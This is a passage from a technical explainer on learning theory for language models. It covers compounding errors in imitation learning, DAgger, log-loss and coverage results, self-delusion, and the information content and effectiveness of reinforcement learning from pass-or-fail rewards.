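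Su and colleagues found that less careful generation can make a model worse at predicting real text. They used one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to generate text and a second copy to learn from it. When the generator stayed unchanged, the learner's perplexity on real web text rose from 24.7 to 26.6. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, so this is an increase of about 0.1 bits per token.) They then trained the generator with RL. When they rewarded text that GPT-2 found likely, the generator produced extremely repetitive text, and the learner's perplexity rose to 32.9. When they rewarded text only for how much the learner improved on the current batch, the generator drifted towards noise, and perplexity rose to 29.0. A reward based on estimated epiplexity avoided both failures, but perplexity was 27.4, still higher than with the unchanged generator.

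Despite their worse perplexity, all the learners trained on synthetic text scored higher than the original GPT-2 after fine-tuning on seven language-understanding tasks, by 2.0 to 2.8 points on average. This is thin evidence of a benefit, because most of the gain came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, on which the original model's own score varied by about 9.5 points between runs. Mixtures of real and synthetic text did better than either alone. When the writer and learner both started from random parameters, the procedure achieved nothing, which suggests that the useful signal came from what GPT-2 had already learned from human text.

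Systems that generate their own tasks and answers face the same problem over many rounds. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, review systems in which one model sets problems, solves them and judges the solutions. Many of these improve quickly and then stall or decline. One model drifted towards setting trivial programming problems whose answer was the input. In their own coding experiments, they estimated the epiplexity of the generated data over successive rounds and found that it fluctuated wildly instead of rising. Asking for a program that fits given inputs and outputs produced much more learnable data than asking for the output of a given program, which is consistent with the idea that hard-to-reverse computations leave the most to learn. They caution that epiplexity is new and not yet widely validated,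 and that a high value doesn't mean the structure is useful for the task. They recommend that such systems keep bringing in outside documents, and they point to earlier systems that avoided drifting by periodically checking the model's judgements against known correct answers.

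## What theory says about copying demonstrations

A model that learns from demonstrations is trained only on situations the demonstrator encountered. When it acts, its own choices lead to other situations, some of them unlike anything in its training data. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the problem with a driving game. A person drives around a track while a program records each screen image and the matching steering angle. A simple linear predictor then learns to map images to angles. It predicts the angles well, even on held-out recordings. But when it drives, it sooner or later steers slightly wrong, the kart drifts from the middle of the road, and the screen shows a view that was rare in the recordings. The predictor steers worse on such views, so the kart drifts further and leaves the road. This happens three or four times a lap, and recording more laps doesn't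 help.

### How errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a limit on how much worse a cloned policy can perform than its demonstrator. The limit applies to a task with $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, where the cloned policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the demonstrator visits.

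One way to derive the limit is to follow the first mistake. Until then the clone has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar situations, and the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most the error rate at that step, $\epsilon_t$. After the mistake we know nothing about how the clone will behave, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every step that remains. The expected extra cost is then at most

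$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t \;=\; T^2 \epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the limit is an expected loss of 10 steps. If one error did not lead to others, the expected loss would be 0.1 steps. The clone reaches the limit if all its errors fall on the first step, because it then has a 10% chance of going wrong immediately and losing all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly and the clone never recovers, it loses about 4.9 steps on average. Doubling the length of the task doubles the expected loss from independent errors but quadruples the limit.

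### Asking the demonstrator again

The recordings lack the situations that the clone gets into, so an obvious remedy is to collect those situations and ask the demonstrator what to do in them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) does this with an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The first policy learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then drives, mistakes included, while the demonstrator gives the correct action for every situation it reaches. These answers go into the dataset but do not control the kart. A new policy then learns from everything collected so far and drives, and the process repeats.

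In the kart game, DAgger added one lap of new data per round. After five rounds its policy almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did. Ordinary cloning did not improve with the same amount of data, because good laps are all much alike. The gap in the cloning data was clearer in a second test, on Super Mario Bros., where the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no example of how to get away from one at close range. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the expert then provided the right actions for getting free.

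DAgger's guarantee replaces $T^2\epsilon$ with roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $u$ is 3, the example above comes to 0.3 instead of 10. On a cliff road, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the improvement disappears. The error rate $\epsilon$ here is an average over the situations that the learners themselves reached. If no policy of the chosen kind can fit the expert's answers in all those situations, $\epsilon$ will be large and the guarantee will be weak.

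DAgger is still imitation learning, because it trains the policy to copy the expert's answers and uses no reward. But its dataset can't be assembled before training starts, because the current policy determines which situations need an answer. The expert therefore has to stay available throughout. On-policy distillation, described in the first section, has the same structure, with a teacher network in place of the expert. Pretraining can't work this way, because the people who wrote the web text aren't available to show how they would have continued a paragraph the model started.

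### The reply from log loss

If the quadratic limit described language models accurately, their long answers would be unreliable. Even with only one error per 10,000 tokens, a 10,000-token answer could be as bad as possible. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that compounding errors fundamentally limit models that write one token at a time.

Foster, Block and Misra replied in 2024 that the dependence on length can disappear when the learner minimises log loss, the loss language models use. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the argument for text. The log probabilities of the tokens add up to the log probability of the whole response. A learner that minimises the total is therefore doing maximum-likelihood estimation on whole responses, and statisticians have long known how accurate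 that is. Let $\Pi$ be a finite set of candidate models that includes the demonstrator's own policy $\pi^*$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the candidate with the lowest loss on $n$ demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole responses, which is zero when they are identical. For any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the complete response, the clone's average falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $D_H$. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.061, whether the responses have 100 tokens or 100,000.

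This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. They hold the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, whereas Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed, and a longer demonstration also contains more decisions to learn from. The $n$ demonstrations reduce the difference between the clone's whole responses and the demonstrator's, and if the clone rarely leaves the demonstrator's path, how badly it does after leaving matters less.

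The result depends on how rewards are scaled. The score above is for the complete response and never exceeds 1, which suits a proof or a program that either works or doesn't. If the learner can lose up to 1 point at each of $T$ steps, as in the driving game, the limit is multiplied by $T$, so it grows in proportion to length, which is still better than growing with the square of length. The result also requires that the number of candidates not grow with length. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, meets this condition because it uses the same parameters at every position, but a learner with a separate policy for each step would not.

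The formula shows that compounding error isn't an unavoidable result of generating text token by token, but it makes no useful prediction about a real model if one simply counts parameter settings. A network of 70 billion parameters at two bytes each has so many possible settings that the limit would fall below 1 only after about 1.5 trillion demonstrations.

### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

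The assumption most likely to fail is that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, a failure called misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples from language modelling: a model of limited size representing all the text on the internet, and a small student model learning from a powerful teacher. They prove that length then matters again. In some cases the best candidate has a squared distance of $\epsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, but minimizing log loss selects one whose squared distance is about $T\epsilon^2$.

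This can happen with just two candidates. Suppose the first matches the demonstrator exactly on 999 prompts in 1,000, but on the remaining prompt gives every token a tenth of the probability it should have. The second gives half its probability to the demonstrator's response on every prompt and half to a wrong one. If responses have 1,000 tokens, the first candidate's extra loss averages $0.001 \times 1000 \times \ln 10$, or 2.3, and the second's is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Log loss therefore favors the second candidate, even though it is wrong half the time. The first candidate's extra loss is proportional to response length, so with 100-token responses it would be only 0.23, and log loss would favor the first candidate instead.

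In principle, the same demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a technique from statistics, the $\rho$-estimator, comes within a constant factor of the best candidate at any length. It compares candidates on whole responses and limits how much any one response can count, so the blind spot in the example would barely matter. But it has to compare every pair of candidates, which isn't practical for large networks.

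Methods that add up a separate loss for each token provably cannot avoid a factor that grows in proportion to $T$. This limit is less serious for language models than it sounds, because the proof uses candidates that share no parameters between positions and a best candidate whose squared distance from the demonstrator is $2^{-T}$, which is far too small to notice in practice. For a simplified class of language models with fixed features, no computationally efficient algorithm can remove nearly all of the growth with length, given a standard assumption from cryptography. For a vocabulary of only two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor by any chosen constant.

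Even the best available candidate will make mistakes, and the distance between two distributions doesn't reflect how serious they are. One clone might misspell a variable's name in a comment and another might misspell it in the code, and both could be equally far from the demonstrator. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that a learner that is bound to make some mistakes has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious and lead to further errors. In this example, that would mean running the program.

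Continuous actions cause more serious trouble. The log-loss result requires the clone to choose the demonstrator's exact action most of the time. This is possible with tokens, but a steering angle is a real number, so a learned angle will almost never equal the demonstrated one. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in stable systems, where disturbances die away on their own. The paper constructs two possible systems, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too little data to tell which one it is in. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but makes the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert. In simulations of such a system, zero or random control signals eventually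 gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

Their result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, if the learned policy is smooth and reacts to the current state with at most a fixed amount of noise. Roboticists often use policies that break these conditions, such as diffusion policies, which draw actions from a more flexible distribution, and action chunking, where the robot commits to several actions at once. Both reduced the errors in the simulations. Ordinary cloning also works if the expert's behaviour varies enough for the data to cover states near its usual path. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that in an unstable system, the exponential growth of errors can make any method that learns from demonstrations alone fail.

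### When the demonstrator knew more than the learner

A learner that copies a demonstrator can fail even with unlimited data and a perfect fit if the demonstrator acted on information the learner never receives. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this with a game in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The learner's data record which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but not what the demonstrator knew beforehand.

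A model that fits these data perfectly gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and whichever box it is, predicts a prize with certainty. Both predictions are correct for the demonstrator. Now let the model choose. It picks box 1 at random and, having done so, is certain that box 1 holds the prize, although the true chance is one half. If $\theta$ is the box with the prize and $a$ the box opened, its inference is

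$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{P(a{=}1 \mid \theta{=}1)\,P(\theta{=}1)}{P(a{=}1)} = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 1$$

The factor $P(a{=}1 \mid \theta{=}1)$ makes the choice count as evidence about the prize. This is right when an informed person made the choice, but wrong when the model in effect chose at random. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. If a demonstrator were right only 90% of the time, the model would be 90% confident that the box it picked at random held the prize. Another million recorded games would not help, because they would confirm that the boxes demonstrators open usually contain prizes.

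The football report from the first section has the same structure. A model writing such a report has to pick a score, say 3–1, and in its training data a score in the opening paragraph was nearly always the real one. So the model then describes how the four goals were scored.

The correct procedure is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which in causal notation means replacing $P(\theta \mid a)$ with $P(\theta \mid do(a))$. In the game this is $P(\theta)$, or one half. The model can still learn from what happens next. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, the prize must be in box 2. Ortega and colleagues note that in longer games, a policy that does not treat its own choices as evidence but learns from their results will approach the expert's policy under broad conditions. Supervised training can teach a model to do this, but it needs a counterfactual error signal, based roughly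 on what the expert would have done in the learner's place rather than on a recording of what the expert did.

Self-delusion does not arise if the learner can see everything the demonstrator acted on. It also does little harm when the learner can infer the hidden information from its observations. A model that summarises a document in its prompt is close to this case, because the document contains the facts it needs.

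When the learner can't be given more information, giving the demonstrator less may help. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) asked people to demonstrate two maze games while seeing only their immediate surroundings. These players had to search for the goal, while players with the full view went straight to it. The learner received the full view in both cases, so only the behaviour it copied differed. The researchers collected 20 demonstrations on each of 200 levels. On new levels, models trained to copy the players with the restricted view did significantly better than models trained to copy the others. Hiding the shape of the hole from the human operator had the same effect when a real robot was trained to fit pegs into holes.

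They also derived an upper limit on the clone's shortfall on new tasks. One term in it grows as $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is the amount of information, in the information-theory sense, that the demonstrator used about the particular task, and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving this term takes either four times as many tasks or a quarter of the information. A blindfolded player has to search, so it takes longer and may miss the best solution, but this matters little if the only aim is to reach the goal. The writers of text already on the web can't be blindfolded now, so the nearest equivalent would be records of people working something out without knowing the answer, including their dead ends.

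### Demonstrations of answers the model does not know

A related argument is that fine-tuning a model on questions and correct answers can teach it to make things up. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg spelled it out in a post the same month. Goldberg (2023) distinguishes two cases. If the model already learned the answer in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to use that knowledge. If it didn't, the model can only memorise that one answer or learn a more general habit of producing answers it has no basis for. Developers want training to generalise, which in the second case means learning that habit. They can't simply remove the harmful examples, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

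Suppose a model is asked for an obscure person's year of birth, and every demonstrator who answers such questions has looked the year up. Given what the model has learned, 20 years are equally plausible. It minimizes the imitation loss by giving each year a probability of 5% and "I don't know" a probability of zero, because no demonstrator ever wrote that. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated as a forecast of what the demonstrator will write. But when the model has to answer, it states a single year in the demonstrators' confident tone and is wrong 95% of the time. More demonstrations by well-informed people would only strengthen this pattern.

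Adding demonstrations of "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem by itself, because they reflect what the demonstrator didn't know rather than what the model has learned. Goldberg points out that the same problem arises when models are trained on a stronger model's outputs, as many open models were in 2023. The student model learns to assert facts that only the teacher had learned, and may learn to decline questions it could have answered.

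A reward can depend on which questions this particular model can answer, because it scores the model's own attempts. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer. If the model answers some kind of question correctly with probability $p$, its average reward for answering is $p - 3(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75. RL would then favour answering questions above that threshold and abstaining on the rest, even though nobody has listed which are which. This works only to the extent that the model can distinguish the two kinds of question.

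If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance, so RL too will teach the model to guess. Goldberg recommends a strong penalty for wrong answers and a medium-low score for abstaining, but warns that the balance is hard to get right and that a model may learn to abstain too often. RL also can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, so he suggests first teaching the phrase with some demonstrations.

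Goldberg concludes that developers must use RL for questions of this kind, but he uses the term broadly to mean any method in which something outside the model scores its answers. A developer could also ask the model each question several times, check the answers, and write "I don't know" as the demonstration for each question it usually gets wrong. The final training step would then be ordinary supervised learning. But the dataset would suit only that model, and the developer could not write it without first collecting and checking the model's answers.

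## What theory says about learning from reward

RL starts from a base model, which gives every possible response some probability, however small, and shifts probability towards the responses that earn a reward. No demonstrator's behaviour limits what the model can learn, so in principle RL can take it well beyond anything in its training text. But the model first has to produce a response that earns a reward, and each attempt supplies very little information.

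### The best policy under a penalty

With the penalty that keeps the policy close to the base model, written $\pi_0$ below, training aims for the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the formula for code length, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study this objective, which has an exact solution:

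$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The new probability is the old one times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This solution is the best because the objective equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when the policy is $\pi^*$.

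If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the starting model's odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. A right answer that starts at a probability of 0.1% rises to about 96%, but one that starts at one in a billion reaches only about 0.002%.

| Base model's chance of a right answer | Best policy at β = 0.1 | Best policy at β = 0.05 |
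|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | above 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% |

Each column has a fairly sharp boundary between answers that training can bring within reach and answers that it can't. The boundary depends partly on the developer's choice of $\beta$, because halving $\beta$ squares the factor. Some developers drop the penalty, and the best policy is then right every time, however rare right answers were at the start.

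Training may never reach that policy. If one attempt in a billion succeeds, only about one in 125 million groups of eight would contain a success, and all the other groups would leave the parameters unchanged. So without a penalty, the limit on RL is the difficulty of finding a success to reinforce.

### Problems that share parameters

The formula assumes that the probability of every response to every prompt can change independently. Under that assumption, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that training multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses to a prompt by the same factor. If the base model finds an algebraic solution nine times as often as a geometric one, so does the trained model. The paper also shows that pass@k cannot fall for any $k$.

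Pass@k does fall in real networks. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with an unusually long RL run, with its base model on 3,404 questions. They used at least 1,024 attempts at each question. The trained model solved 48 questions that the base model missed, and missed 175 that the base model solved. Luck explains some of these changes, but luck alone would have produced about as many gains as losses.

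Gradient training departs from the formula even on a single problem. Suppose a model has a separate adjustable score for each response, and gives one right answer, A, a probability of 9% and another, B, 1%. The average policy-gradient update raises a right answer's score in proportion to how often the model produces it, so A's score rises nine times as fast as B's. Once A dominates, B loses probability even though it is correct. This does no harm on that problem, since A solves it, but a network uses the same parameters for all its problems, and B's approach may be the only one that works on another.

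Shared parameters can also take a model further than the formula allows. Suppose a hard problem takes 12 steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 1.9 million attempts, and under the formula with $\beta = 0.1$, training would raise this rate to about 1%. Now suppose RL uses only two-step problems that need the same kind of step. The model solves 9% of these at the start, which gives RL plenty of successes to reinforce. If practice makes each step 95% reliable, the model will solve the 12-step problem 54% of the time, even though it never solved it during training. A later section covers experiments on whether real networks generalize in this way to actions they never tried.

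### Coverage

For RL to find something to reinforce, the base model doesn't have to be right often, but it must not make right answers too rare. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of this. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution that the training data came from and $\hat\pi$ the trained model. The coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

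This is the share of responses in the data that the model produces at least $N$ times less often than the people who wrote the data would, so a lower value is better. If one writer in 100 would answer a question with a certain proof, and the model produces that proof once in 5,000 attempts, the model produces it 50 times less often than the writers. The proof therefore counts as missed at $N = 10$ but not at $N = 100$.

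Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the data contain a right answer 10% of the time, and the model misses a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data's responses at $N/10$, then best-of-N falls short by about $10\epsilon$. They don't prove the same for RL methods such as GRPO, where they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

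Cross-entropy, the usual pretraining loss, is a poor guide to coverage. The divergence between data and model is the average of $\log(\pi_D/\hat\pi)$, whereas coverage concerns only the responses where this ratio is large. A general inequality connects them, $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \mathrm{KL}/(\log N - 1)$, but it is too loose to be useful for long responses because the divergence adds up over tokens. If a model's loss is 0.01 nats above the best possible at each token, the divergence over 10,000 tokens is 100, and the bound on coverage falls below the trivial value of 1 only when $N$ exceeds about $10^{44}$.

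Their main theorem shows that next-token prediction does much better than this. If a model makes a training response at least $N$ times less likely than the true distribution does, its log likelihood on that response is lower by at least $\log N$. A model that misses many responses in this way can recover only a little of that loss on the others, because its probabilities must sum to one. It therefore will not have the highest likelihood, so training will not select it. The resulting limit on missed responses does not depend explicitly on response length, and it tightens as $N$ grows.

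Cross-entropy and coverage can give very different results when some responses are rare. Suppose one kind of response makes up 1 in 10,000 of the data and is absent from a training sample of 5,000. The model that fits the sample best gives it a probability of zero, so the model's cross-entropy on the full distribution is infinite even though it misses only 1 response in 10,000. Chen and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. The final divergence grew in proportion to response length, but coverage did not depend on length. Coverage also predicted pass@N better than divergence did when $N$ was large.

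A better loss still doesn't guarantee better coverage. In the same experiments, the divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The theorem also assumes that some candidate model matches the data exactly, and it applies to the best-fitting model rather than the one gradient descent finds. The paper proves that coverage can again depend on length under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and that rescaling each update by the size of its gradient removes this dependence.

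These results help explain how pretraining can prepare a model for tasks that barely affect its loss. In the detective novel from the section on compression, naming the murderer saved only 3 bits. A model that cannot solve the crime may still assign each of the eight suspects a probability of one in eight. The model is only guessing, but its coverage is excellent because RL would sample the right name about once in every eight attempts.

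### The cost of finding a good answer

When a base model has poor coverage, RL must search for good responses that the model rarely produces. Foster and colleagues prove limits on how efficient an algorithm can make this search. They measure coverage by the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for a response to the base model's, $C = \max \pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$. This is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a good one. In their setting, an algorithm must either check the reward of a sizeable share of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text, or draw at least on the order of $C$ samples, up to a ceiling set by $\beta$.

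In the proof, one prompt has a single good response, which the base model rarely produces, and nothing indicates which response it is. An algorithm can search for parameter settings that make the response common, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. It can instead sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about $C$ attempts.

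This limits the number of samples, but the number of reward checks can be far smaller, which matters when a check is expensive, such as when a person has to grade a proof. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws many responses from the base model but checks only those that differ enough from the ones it has already checked. The number of checks then depends on how many ways responses can differ, not on how rare a good response is. Common RL methods check whatever the current policy produces, so when coverage is poor they need more checks as well as more samples.

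A further result weakens the limit considerably. Under an extra assumption about how the best policy can be represented, an algorithm that explores one token or short passage at a time needs good coverage only at each step. In the 12-step problem above, a right step turns up about once every three or four tries, so a learner that could judge each step and restart from any point would need a few dozen tries instead of 1.9 million. In practice, it is hard to judge a step before knowing how the attempt ends.

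All these theorems concern models in which training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features, and their lower bounds describe the worst case. Real problems usually provide some hints, such as when a program passes half its tests. So we can't use the theorems to predict how many samples a given RL run needs, but they show that no general-purpose exploration method can make up for a base model's lack of useful knowledge about the task.

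### What zero successes can show

A base model's support is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. A language model computes its probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so its support includes every finite text unless the developer blocks some tokens. People sometimes simplify the limit to the claim that RL cannot leave the base model's support, which, taken literally, excludes almost nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore use "empirical support", the set of questions that a model gets right at least once in a fixed number of attempts.

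If a model fails a question 8,192 times in a row, then with 95% confidence its chance of success per attempt is below about 1 in 2,700. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reweighting formula would raise a chance of 1 in 2,700 to 89%. So when a trained model solves a question that its base model missed thousands of times, RL may have taught it something new or only amplified a rare success, and we can't tell which by counting successes.

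An RL run that makes 16 attempts at such a prompt on each of only a dozen visits will probably never produce a correct answer, unless training on other problems makes that answer more likely in the meantime.

### One bit per attempt

A separate line of argument counts information. A pass-or-fail reward has two possible values, so an attempt supplies at most 1 bit. If attempts succeed with probability $p$, the average is

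$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail reward gives an average of one bit of information per attempt when the success rate is one half. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, it gives about 0.011 bits, because nearly every attempt fails and a failure was almost certain beforehand.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord quantifies the comparison between RL and pretraining. Early in pretraining, a token can supply at most about 16 bits, the information needed to pick one token from a large vocabulary. Once the model predicts text fairly well, the figure falls to about 3 bits. As a rough check, Ord assumes GPT-4 had about $10^{12}$ parameters, or $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits of storage, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

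For RL, Ord uses the first version of DeepSeek-R1, which wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. At that length, RL provides less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, which lowers the rate to less than 1 bit per million tokens. At the DeepSeek-R1 rate, if pretraining and RL processed equal numbers of tokens, RL would supply about one part in 30,000 of the information. The gap is wider per hour of computing, because writing tokens one at a time uses hardware less efficiently than reading existing text.

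Another version of the argument plots the information RL supplies against the success rate on a logarithmic scale, assuming that each tenfold improvement takes about the same computing power. On this plot, RL supplies almost no information for most of the climb from random guessing, and a useful amount only near the end. The assumption is shaky because researchers have measured regularities in loss, and it isn't clear that these carry over to success rates. Going from 90% to 99% may well take as much computing power as getting to 90%. The practical advice that follows is sounder, which is to raise the success rate by imitation first and then use RL on problems that the model solves about half the time.

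For a single answer, a demonstration gives at least as much information as a pass-or-fail mark on a guess, no matter how often guesses succeed. Anyone who has the right answer can use it to mark the guess, but a failing mark doesn't reveal the right answer.

### Bits of selection

The argument can also start from probabilities instead of tokens. In a made-up example from this debate, a random policy completes a task with probability $10^{-100}$, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%. Imitation therefore improves the probability by a factor of $10^{97}$, or about 322 doublings, and RL by a factor of 900, or about 10 doublings. If each doubling counts as one bit of selection, imitation contributes about 322 bits and RL about 10.

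This calculation correctly reflects that a random policy is extremely far from competence and that pretraining covers nearly all of that distance. But the 322 bits depend heavily on the starting point. If the task also required a long standard licence notice at the top of the file, a random policy would be far less likely to succeed, and the calculation would credit imitation with hundreds more bits for copying the notice, while RL's score would stay at 10.

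The count also gives little weight to reliability. Raising a step's success rate from 90% to 99.9% counts as only 0.15 bits. Over a task of 100 such steps, that adds up to 15 bits and raises the chance of finishing from about 1 in 38,000 to about 90%. A user would notice that change, but would have seen no difference from the first 300 bits or so in the made-up example. Most people who use the example agree that RL makes a very large practical difference. They are using it to describe where a model's knowledge came from.

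### Few bits, well aimed

If RL supplies so little information, its speed is surprising. It often improves a model noticeably within tens of updates, and pretraining does nothing comparable that quickly. One explanation is that all the information in the reward is relevant to the task being trained, whereas little of the information in pretraining data is relevant to any particular task, so RL has a weaker signal but far less noise.

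Ten updates with 1,000 attempts each supply at most 10,000 bits, which is too few to learn a language. But if a base model can already approach a task in 1,000 different ways, picking out the best one takes only 10 bits. RL from random parameters was so slow in the era of Atari games for the same reason. Those agents had to learn to see, act and win from the score alone.

RL still adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt, and only comparison between attempts filters out the irrelevant ones. In a group of eight attempts, two successes might each be weighted +0.75 and six failures −0.25. A phrase that appears in one success and three failures then gets +0.75 from the success and −0.75 from the failures, which cancel, while a step that appears only in the successes gets a net positive push. Pretraining has no such cancellation, because predicting the phrase is part of its objective.

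How much a model learns from a bit also depends on how training uses it. Plain RL maximises the average success rate. For a problem with success rate $p$, the update equals $p$ times the average gradient of the successful attempts, so a problem at 1 in 1,000 has almost no influence. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximise $\log p$ instead, which divides the update by $p$. They also give the connection to repeated attempts:

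$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k$$

Plain RL uses only the first term of the series. The paper's method uses as many terms as there are attempts per problem. It changes one line of GRPO, dividing by the group's average reward instead of the standard deviation.

One experiment tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, because supervised learning can maximise $\log p$ exactly there. An image classifier guessed categories and received a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Plain RL made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 guesses per image. With enough guesses, the reweighted version came close to ordinary supervised training. Both used the same binary reward, which provides at most 1 bit per guess, so that limit can't explain why plain RL failed.

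The test favors RL in that ImageNet has only 1,000 categories, so 1,024 random guesses include the right one about 64% of the time, and a right guess reveals the label. No practical number of random guesses would find a long proof that often, and when every attempt fails, the reweighted method learns nothing either.

### Measuring what each method stores

The bit counts so far are upper limits on what a model could learn. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured what training actually stored. They attached a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable parameters, to a frozen model with half a billion parameters. They trained one copy by SFT and another by GRPO on the same 2,000 additions of three-digit numbers. The base model solved 77% of new additions, and both methods raised this to around 94%.

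To measure how much each adapter had stored about its particular examples, they took the number of bits it saved on the training answers and subtracted the number it saved on new ones. They then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other additions. SFT had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples and GRPO about 57. SFT stored roughly three times as much without being clearly more accurate, which suggests that the extra bits contributed little to the skill. GRPO had made 48,000 attempts, so its ceiling was 48,000 bits, which is far too high to explain why it stored only about 57.

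In a second task, Tan and colleagues mixed ordinary questions about personnel records with questions whose answers were random codes, which a model could know only from training. The model stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit codes when trained with SFT, but none of either when trained with GRPO. After GRPO, only between 0 and 10 of its 1,536 guesses were right even for the two-digit codes that occurred most often in the data, and it never produced a correct eight-digit code.

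Tan and colleagues conclude that the one-bit limit applies to answers the model does not already produce. When a model often gives the right answer, a reward reinforces the whole answer at once, however many bits it would take to write down. Their experiments used one small model and two artificial tasks, but the conclusion is what one would expect from the coverage theorems.

### Why companies pay for it

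AI companies spend a large share of their computing power on RL, even though it seems inefficient. A company that divides its budget well will keep moving money to whichever training stage gains more from the next dollar, until the two stages gain about the same. Heavy spending on RL is therefore good evidence that the companies think its bits have some value.

Pretraining and RL can be equally valuable at the margin and still have contributed very different amounts in total. Pretraining has strongly diminishing returns. By one common estimate, ten times the computing power removes only about 11% of the loss that a model could still eliminate. A company that has already pretrained on most of the useful text may therefore gain more from additional RL than from more pretraining, even though the model would be useless without the pretraining it has had.

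Distillation costs companies much less than learning from reward, but it can only copy skills that another model already has. If no available model or person has demonstrated a skill well, there is nothing to copy. Writing an automatic check can also take far less human work than writing out thousands of expert solutions.

### Which conclusions the bit count supports

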